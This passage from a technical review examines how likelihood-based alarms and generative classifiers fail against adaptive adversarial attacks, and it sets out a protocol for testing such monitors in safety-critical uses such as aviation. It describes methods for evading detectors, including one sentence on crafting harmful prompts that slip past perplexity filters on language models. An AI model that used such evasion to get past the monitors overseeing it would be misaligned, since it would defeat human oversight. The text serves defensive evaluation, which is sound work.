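These attacks targeted only the classifier, not PixelDefend. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradients, which an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel, vanished in the long repair process. Ten hours of computation produced 100 images, and none fooled PixelDefend. Song and colleagues also argued that changes that make an image more likely have little in common with changes that mislead a classifier, so it would be hard to do both at once, and they invited other researchers to try.

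### An attacker who knows the defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got past PixelDefend's repair process by using approximate gradients. Accuracy with an ordinary classifier fell from the reported 46% to 9%, and PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier. The defence had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Athalye and colleagues found this weakness in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference.

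Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested whether likelihoods from PixelCNN, a generative model, could be used to detect adversarial images. PixelCNN gave new CIFAR-10 photographs an average of 3.02 bits per dimension, where a higher number means a less likely image. Flagging images above 4.68 caught 99.7% of adversarial images made without regard to the detector, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The researchers then searched for images that the classifier got wrong and PixelCNN rated as likely. The same threshold caught 0% of these, and their likelihoods were higher than those of the original photographs.

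The threshold is 1.66 bits per dimension above the average photograph, or about 5,100 bits per image, so an attacker can lower an image's likelihood considerably without triggering the alarm. The attacker can probably also offset changes that lower the likelihood by smoothing away a little detail, because these models give simple images high density. An alarm that also flagged very high likelihoods might catch some of the images that Uesato's group made, but an attacker who can move the score from far below the normal range to above it can probably stop within that range.

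The detection rates of 99.7% and 0% measure different things. If each of 3,072 colour values can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, one photograph has up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions, or about $10^{3780}$. A test on fixed images checks only the version that a particular attack produced. An adaptive opponent, who designs the attack around the defence, needs only one version that fools the classifier and does not trigger the alarm. A result on fixed altered images is therefore weak evidence of how the alarm performs against an opponent who can see or estimate the score. Perplexity filters on prompts have the same limit, since someone who can estimate the perplexity can search for a harmful prompt that reads like ordinary text.

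Keeping the model secret may not prevent this. Uesato and colleagues also attacked their own version of PixelDefend without using its gradients, by trying slightly different images and observing how the output changed. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 10%. Another defence, which cleaned images with an autoencoder, had won a competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. When Uesato's group attacked the cleaning step and the classifier together, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%. Tests on fixed images can still rule out a defence, because an alarm that misses attacks designed without knowledge of it will not stop attacks designed to evade it.

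### Choosing the class that makes the image most likely

PixelDefend added a density model to an ordinary classifier, which remained vulnerable. A generative classifier instead uses densities to classify. It learns a density $p(x\mid y)$ for each class $y$ and, if all classes are equally common, picks the class under which the image is most likely. It can use the same densities to reject an image that is unlikely under every class.

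Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained one variational autoencoder for each handwritten digit. Because attackers can also fool an encoder, they did not use the encoders at test time. Instead, they searched for the code that best explained the image, starting with 8,000 random codes for each digit. This gives a bound $\ell_y$ on the log-likelihood under each digit, which they turned into a confidence:

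$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y}+\eta}{\sum_c\left(e^{\alpha\ell_c}+\eta\right)}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the scale, and the small constant $\eta$ prevents high confidence on images that fit no digit. Suppose $e^{\alpha\ell}$ is 1 for the digit three and 0.0001 for each of the other nine digits. Without $\eta$, the confidence in three is 99.9%. For an unrecognisable image, all ten values might be a million times smaller, but the confidence would still be 99.9%. With $\eta=0.01$, the confidence is 92% for the first image and 10% for the second, which is chance level for ten digits.

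The table gives accuracy under the most effective attack found for each image. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, which is measured from 0 to 1. The binary version first rounds every pixel to black or white.

| Limit on the change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Generative | Generative, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
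| 0.3 at every pixel | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Any change to 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network did well only against the kind of change it had trained on. The generative classifier was much more robust to the other two kinds, and the changes that fooled it often made the digit look ambiguous to people too. Schott and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the distance an attack needs, which averaged 0.69. Their own attacks needed a median distance of 2.3, so the true minimum probably lies between the two. The approach did not extend easily to photographs, and a preliminary version was only 54% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

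*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) presents another generative classifier, which also rejects suspicious inputs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that only one of the four terms in its score had much influence on the predicted class. By attacking that term, they reduced accuracy to below 5% on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. This attack made no attempt to evade the rejection step, which looks for unusual class probabilities, yet that step caught only 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered photographs. A second attack, designed to evade the rejection step too, succeeded on every photograph. The version of the classifier for photographs used features from an ordinary classifier, so the attacker only had to give an image features like those of another class.

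Tramèr and colleagues at least partly defeated all thirteen defences they studied. The developers had already tested nearly all of these defences with adaptive attacks, so a defence that withstands its developers' attacks may still be weak.

### Why photographs are harder than digits

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that even an almost perfect generative classifier can miss adversarial examples. A version of their construction with specific numbers has two equally common classes, A and B, in 1,000 dimensions:

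- 99.9% of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, and 0.1% lies in the ball inside it.
- 0.001% of class B lies in the ball, and the rest lies far outside the shell. An input in the ball is therefore 100 times more likely to belong to A.
- The model describes B perfectly but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell. The ball has only about $10^{-41}$ of their combined volume, so the model puts almost none of A there and assigns inputs in the ball to B.

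The model's divergence from the data is only about 0.04 nats, yet an attacker can move any input from the shell into the ball by shifting it a distance of at most 0.1. The model then assigns it the wrong class and a likelihood about $10^{36}$ times higher, so an alarm for low likelihood does not go off. A small divergence therefore does not guarantee that such an alarm will detect altered inputs, though real images need not have this geometry.

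Fetaya and colleagues also trained versions of Glow as generative classifiers, which were about 99% accurate on digits and 84% accurate on CIFAR-10. They tried two attacks that took the likelihood alarm into account. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based attack fooled the classifier undetected on at most 6% of images, while the attack that used only the system's decisions did so on 100%. Testing only the gradient-based attack would have made the alarm seem strong.

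On digits, the second attack never succeeded when it took the alarm into account. The version that ignored the alarm fooled the classifier undetected in 36% to 43% of attempts, so undetected adversarial digits did exist, and the adaptive version failed to find them.

Blends of two images suggest why the CIFAR-10 alarm failed. Fetaya and colleagues mixed 1,179 pairs of photographs from different classes in varying proportions. The alarm flagged none of the blends, although its threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of real test photographs. An attacker could therefore go from one class to another without passing through images with low likelihood. With digits, only 0.5% of pairs had no flagged blends.

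With digits on photographic backgrounds, the model still classified 98% of them correctly, but blends again received high likelihoods. The problem seems to come from detail unrelated to the class rather than from difficulty telling classes apart. A gap of about 14 nats between the best class and the others is enough for 99.999% confidence, but the likelihoods of real photographs vary by much more than that. A photograph paired with the wrong class can therefore still have a likelihood in the normal range and not trigger the alarm.

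### Diffusion classifiers

More recent generative classifiers use diffusion models. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the usual method, which measures the network's average denoising error for each class and picks the class with the lowest error as a substitute for the one with the highest likelihood. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out that the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes.

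Early results on robustness conflicted. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reports that its classifiers had good accuracy on CIFAR-10 but were still vulnerable to adversarial changes. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reports that a method that raises an image's likelihood before classifying it achieved state-of-the-art robustness, even to adaptive attacks.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, went further and certified that no change below a given size could make their classifier wrong. The certificate covered more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images for changes smaller than a distance of 0.25, and more than 70% for changes smaller than 0.5. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing every colour value by 8 levels is a distance of 1.74, so the certificate does not cover changes as large as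 those used against PixelDefend.

Certifying that an image's predicted class is robust also does not guarantee that a likelihood-based alarm will detect tampering. The predicted class depends on the differences between the classes' log-likelihoods, while the alarm depends on their overall level. Suppose a photograph has a log-likelihood of −5,000 as a cat and −5,020 as a dog. Raising or lowering both by 1,000 would leave the confidence in "cat" unchanged but could move the photograph across the alarm threshold.

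Even when only the predicted class matters, diffusion models have not replaced adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes classifiers that use the features of an existing diffusion model. They gain some robustness with little computation but are less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which tests with a standard set of attacks overestimated the robustness of diffusion models because of obscured gradients, the same problem that affected PixelDefend.

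Detectors based on diffusion models have had mixed results against adaptive attacks. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tests three that identify AI-generated images by how a diffusion model reconstructs them. The detectors worked reliably on unaltered images, but their accuracy fell to nearly 0% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels.

An alarm for a robot did better in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026). The robot uses a denoising network to predict future camera images before it acts, and the attack corrupts those predictions. The alarm, computed from the same network's output, had an AUROC of 0.89 for the smallest changes tested and 1.00 for larger ones. An adaptive attack could push the AUROC below 0.5, but only by no longer corrupting the predictions. Other adaptive attacks might evade the alarm and still corrupt them. The alarm may have done better because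 it responds to the damage the attacker wants to cause. A corrupted prediction is unusual for the network, whereas a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as a dog can still be a likely photograph.

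## Tests that would show a score fit for a given use

An alarm can catch nearly all of one set of altered images and none of another, so good test results support claims only about inputs like those in the test. An evaluation therefore has to start from the intended use. Aviation regulators already ask for evidence tied to that use. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks anyone who proposes an AI system what the boundaries of its operating conditions are, whether the evidence includes abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect drifting data and falling performance after deployment.

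EASA is still preparing binding rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

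### The claim and the cost of each error

The operator first has to state what an alarm means, because this determines the labels the test needs. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs needs examples labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, while an alarm for wrong predictions needs the correct answers (and a reliable way of grading them). Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, keep these claims apart by giving each its own monitor. Their example is software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft:

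- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against stated limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees.
- The image monitor looks for unfamiliar pictures, using their brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges.
- The detector monitor compares values inside the runway detector with those from its correct detections, and looks for signs of an error.

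The operator also needs to know what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose having a person check a document costs 5 euros and letting a wrong one through costs 500 euros. A check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1%, so even an alarm that is usually false may save money. If each false alarm stops a production line, such an alarm may lose money instead.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, recommend specifying a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, because developers cannot measure whether they have met a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". EASA adds that assurance effort should be in proportion to the risk. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A score used only to sort documents for a clerk who reads them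 all therefore needs less evidence than one used to decide which documents go unread.

### Shifts of several kinds and strengths

Likelihoods can rise or fall when inputs become unfamiliar, so the test needs inputs both simpler and more complex than the training data. In camera images, blur removes detail and noise adds it. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage at three strengths to 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways. Each cell gives the share of pictures on which the runway detector made an error, then the share that the image monitor rejected. On undamaged pictures, these figures were 20.2% and 19.1%.

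| Damage | Light | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted blur | 27.2% / 19.6% | 38.6% / 19.4% | 40.7% / 71.7% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% / 34.0% | 42.1% / 100% | 61.6% / 100% |
| Fog | 24.2% / 40.0% | 26.1% / 78.6% | 29.3% / 94.7% |
| Brightness | 28.1% / 81.0% | 45.1% / 98.3% | 60.5% / 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% / 99.8% | 60.0% / 100% | 81.6% / 100% |

Medium frosted blur almost doubled the detector's errors but did not change the monitor's rejection rate. Testing only strong damage would not have revealed this weakness. With light noise, however, the monitor rejected nearly every picture, even though the detector was still right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider such caution acceptable because this kind of damage is rare in practice. Noise from a failing camera may be rare, but fog is common at some airports.

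Changes in content need testing too. Hodge and colleagues distinguish changes in appearance, such as a familiar daytime scene at night, from changes in content, such as a traffic sign absent from the training data. A score can detect one kind well and the other poorly. Some shifts are also gradual. As crops grow around an agricultural robot, for example, no single image looks much stranger than the one before.

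The tester should hold back some kinds of shift until the final test. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors may do well on kinds of unfamiliar data that developers knew about and badly on new ones. This can happen even if nobody trains on the unfamiliar data, because developers may use it to choose settings, as Ren's and Raonic's groups did. A tester could instead develop the score on fog and noise, fix every setting, and only then test it on blur. If people who want to evade the alarm can choose the inputs, the final test also needs to include attacks designed against the score.

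### Changes that should not matter

Hodge and colleagues argue that a good monitor ignores features that are irrelevant to the task. Their example, taken from earlier work, is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and should work equally well under a black one. An alarm triggered by the black ceiling would correctly detect something unfamiliar, but it wouldn't help predict collisions.

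A tester can list changes to the input in advance, along with the effect each should have on the decision. Changing the units of one column in a table should not change any decision, although it shifts every log-density and could push many rows below a fixed threshold. Other changes should not make a bad input acceptable. For example, a meaningless text should still be flagged when it is repeated.

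Protein models fail a test of this second kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Models such as ESM2 are trained on natural proteins to predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain. Their likelihoods correlate with laboratory measurements of how well proteins function, so biologists use them to judge whether a new sequence is viable. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) found in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* that repetition can make the likelihoods worthless for this purpose.

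They measured pseudo-perplexity, which hides each of the $L$ amino acids in turn and averages over the model's predictions:

$$\text{pseudo-perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid \text{all the others})\right)$$

A model that guessed evenly among 20 amino acids would have a pseudo-perplexity of 20, and one that was always certain and right would have a pseudo-perplexity of 1. Kantroo and colleagues noticed that many of the natural sequences with the lowest values contained repeated patterns, so they took 1,000 protein domains, the sections into which biologists divide proteins, and added a copy of each domain to its end. The pseudo-perplexity under ESM2 fell to about 1.

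Random chains of amino acids scored much worse than natural proteins, but when doubled they also reached a pseudo-perplexity of about 1, the best possible score. An alarm for high pseudo-perplexity would therefore flag the random chain but not the doubled one.

ESM2 can fill in a hidden amino acid by copying it from a repeat of the same sequence. In one domain, Kantroo and colleagues hid the thirteenth amino acid, tryptophan. ESM2 sensibly favoured tryptophan and two others with similarly large, water-repelling side chains. With a second copy of the domain attached, it gave tryptophan almost all the probability. Hiding the same position in the second copy made the prediction uncertain again, but hiding a different position there did not. When they replaced the tryptophan in the second copy with lysine, whose electric charge makes it a poor fit, the model gave lysine almost all the probability.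 Thousands of other domains showed the same pattern, so the copy can override what the model learned about proteins.

A repeat doesn't have to be exact to improve the score. A copy with half of its positions changed still scored much better beside the original than alone. Two identical stretches of only ten amino acids were enough for a model to look up one from the other, even with hundreds of random amino acids between them. ESM2 stopped recognising repeats only when the repeated unit was longer than about 1,000 amino acids.

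The effect also depends on the architecture:

- ProGen2, which reads the chain in one direction, has nothing to copy from during the first half. Its perplexity fell sharply but not to 1. If the first copy alone had a perplexity of 16 and the model predicted the second perfectly, the whole would have a perplexity of $\sqrt{16}=4$.
- CARP, a convolutional network, became certain only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids.
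- LC-PLM, which uses another design, never became certain, even with units of 5 to 9 amino acids repeated 32 times, though its pseudo-perplexity fell steadily as the number of repeats grew.

Doubling a natural protein changes it, and some working proteins contain repeats, so a viability score need not stay the same. The random chains are clearer evidence because there is no reason to think that doubling a random chain produces a working protein, though Kantroo and colleagues did not make any of these chains in a laboratory.

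### Cheap baselines

A likelihood score takes a lot of work to build, and a simpler measure may do as well or better, as answer length did against perplexity in question answering. The tester should run simple baselines on the same inputs and at the same false alarm rate. File size is a natural choice for images, length for text, and distance between embeddings for both. Each baseline should flag values that are unusually low as well as unusually high, since unfamiliar inputs may be simpler than familiar ones.

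If the baseline performs nearly as well as the likelihood, a matched comparison shows what the likelihood adds. Suppose the likelihood detects documents from another domain with an AUROC of 0.90, and length alone reaches 0.88. The tester can then compare only pairs of documents of similar length. If the AUROC falls to 0.55 on those pairs, the likelihood was mostly measuring length. If it is still 0.85, the extra computation may be worthwhile.

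The image monitor for runways is a good baseline of this kind for cameras. It fits a curve to each of four image properties across the training pictures and rejects a picture if any property is too low or too high. An engineer can see which property caused an alarm. Dario and colleagues did not test a likelihood score against this monitor, so their results do not show whether one would do better.

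Embedding distance also has weaknesses. Kantroo and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct ESM2's predictions from its embeddings. The reconstruction was worse for repeated proteins than for proteins padded to the same length with random amino acids, and it got worse with each added copy. An embedding-based alarm therefore also has to pass the tests with irrelevant changes. Beating the baselines isn't enough, because the best of several poor detectors may still miss too much.

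### A threshold fixed in advance

Two scores with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold an operator needs. Suppose one score ranks half of the unfamiliar inputs below every familiar one and gives the other half the same distribution of values as familiar inputs. Its AUROC is 0.75, and at a false alarm rate of 1% it detects about 50% of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a second score also has an AUROC of 0.75, but its values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. At the same false alarm rate, it detects about 9%.

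The tester should set the threshold on separate data, for example with conformal prediction, and report the rates of misses and false alarms at that threshold. Hodge and colleagues argue that a low miss rate matters more for safety than a high AUROC, though too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

How many alarms are false depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

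$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is unfamiliar, a detector with 95% detection and a 5% false alarm rate will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs in a set of 100,000 and flag 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only about 2% of its alarms will be right. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% with detection still at 95% leaves about 100 false alarms and raises the share of correct alarms to about 49%.

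Whether 2% is good enough depends on the costs. Suppose every unfamiliar input leads to an error that a check would catch, and that, as above, a check costs 5 euros and an error 500. Without a detector, the 100 errors cost 50,000 euros. With 5% false alarms, the checks cost 25,450 euros and the five missed errors 2,500, so the detector still saves about 22,000 euros. This assumes the person checking stays alert through more than 50 false alarms for each real one, which Hodge and colleagues give reason to doubt. With 0.1% false alarms, the total cost drops to about 3,500 euros.

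The test also has to be large enough to support the claim. If a detector's true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. Zero misses in 300 trials therefore supports a miss rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6%. Supporting a miss rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 trials without a miss. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so claiming a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 3,000 familiar inputs.

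A test set can contain far fewer independent trials than pictures. Dario and colleagues kept all pictures of a runway in the same part of the data, because they judged them too similar to split between training and testing. Their 2,212 test pictures show only 79 runways. If a monitor missed nothing on that many pictures, and each counted as an independent trial, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.14%. If the monitor instead succeeds or fails on all pictures of a runway together, there are only 79 trials, and the limit is 3.7%.

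### Benefit to the whole system

A detector can meet its targets and still do little for the system that uses it. Dario and colleagues measure its effect on the system with three shares of all pictures. Safety gain is the share with an error that the detector caught, residual hazard is the share with an error that it missed, and availability cost is the share on which it rejected a correct prediction. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses similar measures for cars and also points out that unnecessary interventions leave the car without a working perception system.

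The table shows the results on undamaged pictures. The last column, the error rate among the predictions that remain, follows from the other figures.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct predictions refused | Error rate after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
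| Detector | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and detector | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they refused 40.8% of all pictures. They caught errors on 9.7% of pictures, not much more than the 8.2% that refusing the same number at random would have caught. The remaining predictions were wrong almost as often as before. Random refusal is the easiest baseline to run, and a safety gain reported without it can look much better than it is.

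The comparison slightly disadvantages the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to enforce limits rather than predict errors. The error rate is also high partly because the standard was strict. The overlap between the predicted and true runways had to be at least 70% of their combined area, while most studies use a threshold of 50%. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

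The benefit also depends on what happens after an alarm. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether that person can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions. A test of the whole system should therefore include the people who respond to the alarm, or the automatic fallback if no one is there to respond. In June 2026, EASA extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, in which people may have little or no chance to intervene. The alarm must also come early enough for a response. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest it could take.

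### After updates and in live use

Updating a model can create a blind spot. Kantroo and colleagues found an example in models of RNA, whose strands often fold into hairpins. In a hairpin, one stretch pairs with a later stretch that is its reversed complement, as CGGAU pairs with AUCCG. When they appended the reversed complement to random RNA sequences, the pseudo-perplexity collapsed in a model with 650 million parameters, as it had for doubled proteins, but fell only partly in a version with 33.5 million. Appending only the reverse or only the complement had no such effect in either model. Moving from the small model to the large one would therefore make the score worse at rejecting sequences with an appended reversed complement.

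Evaluators need to repeat the whole evaluation, including the choice of threshold, after each update. Hodge and colleagues also recommend that when the environment changes, such as with a new road layout, developers retrain both the model and its detector and write a new safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough.

Between updates, the number of alarms gives an early sign of change. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 independent familiar inputs should produce about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 160 or 40 would mean that something has changed. A fogged lens, for example, could cause the low count by raising the likelihoods.

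Alarm counts don't include misses, because nobody looks at the inputs that the score accepts. The operator can find misses only by checking a random sample of those inputs. If 300 checks find no errors, the arithmetic above supports an error rate below about 1% among accepted inputs, as long as conditions stay the same.

### Claims limited to stated operating conditions

No finite set of shifts can represent all future ones. Hodge and colleagues accept this for systems that work in the open world, which developers cannot fully specify in advance or test exhaustively. Some of the most important cases, such as serious accidents, are also too dangerous or expensive to collect.

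Engineers usually narrow their claims by stating the operating conditions under which a system should work, known as its operational design domain, and promising nothing outside them. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give the example of a system approved only for daytime use between 10 am and 2 pm. Other limits might concern altitude, lighting, weather or location. According to their summary of certification guidance, supervising the environmental conditions during operation is also mandatory.

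Stating the conditions makes the claim testable, provided that someone can measure them. The runway system's stated conditions include clear daylight without fog, but its monitor could check only position and attitude because the data didn't record the weather. Pictures with added fog passed that check, so the image monitor had to detect them.

Showing that the tests cover the stated conditions is also difficult. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA's guidelines require complete coverage. Whether coverage counts as complete depends on how finely the engineer divides the conditions. The runway system's conditions have six parameters, three for position and three for attitude. Dividing each into ten ranges gives a million combinations, of which the system's 6,410 training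 pictures can cover at most 0.64%. Dividing each into three gives a manageable 729 combinations, but each combination groups together very different approaches to the runway.

Experts often cannot say in advance how the parameters depend on each other. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive the boundary from recorded conditions. Each record $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. The functions combine into one score:

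$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\left(1-\alpha_i(x)\right)$$

If two nearby records contribute 0.5 and 0.4, the score is $1-0.5\times0.6=0.7$. A new condition counts as inside if its score reaches a threshold, which is set on held-out records so that it wrongly excludes no more than a stated share of them. Conditions known to be outside must score below the threshold.

This score resembles a density estimate but avoids some of its problems. It never exceeds 1, so a tiny region cannot outrank everything else, and a condition recorded once counts as much as one recorded a thousand times. With suitable scaling, the choice of units does not affect the score. However, the method works on a few measured quantities, such as altitude and speed, so it cannot replace a check on the thousands of values in a picture.

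Limiting the claim to certain conditions doesn't remove the need for careful sampling. Suppose 290 of 300 trials take place in good light and 10 in low sun, all without a miss. The overall limit of 1% on the miss rate applies only if low sun is as rare in use as in the trials. For low sun alone, ten trials without a miss support an upper limit of only about 26%. Narrow conditions also make a system less useful. The claim can't be limited this way for a car meant to drive anywhere, so the objection still applies there.

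### The protocol

| Step | What to do | Reason to reject the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | State what an alarm means, the operating conditions and the highest acceptable error rates | No available label could prove an alarm right or wrong |
| 2. Shifts | Test several kinds and strengths, simpler and more complex than the training data, with some unseen until the end | It misses a shift that the claim covers |
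| 3. Irrelevant changes | Vary repetition, length, units and background | Sound inputs fail or nonsense passes |
| 4. Baselines | Compare with file size, length, simple image properties and embedding distance | A cheaper score does as well |
| 5. Threshold | Fix it on separate data, then report misses and false alarms with confidence limits | The limits exceed the rates in step 1 |
| 6. System | Count errors caught, errors accepted and correct results refused, and compare with random refusal | Refusals cost more than the errors they prevent |
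| 7. Repetition | Repeat after every update, and check random accepted inputs in live use | Error or alarm rates leave their expected range |
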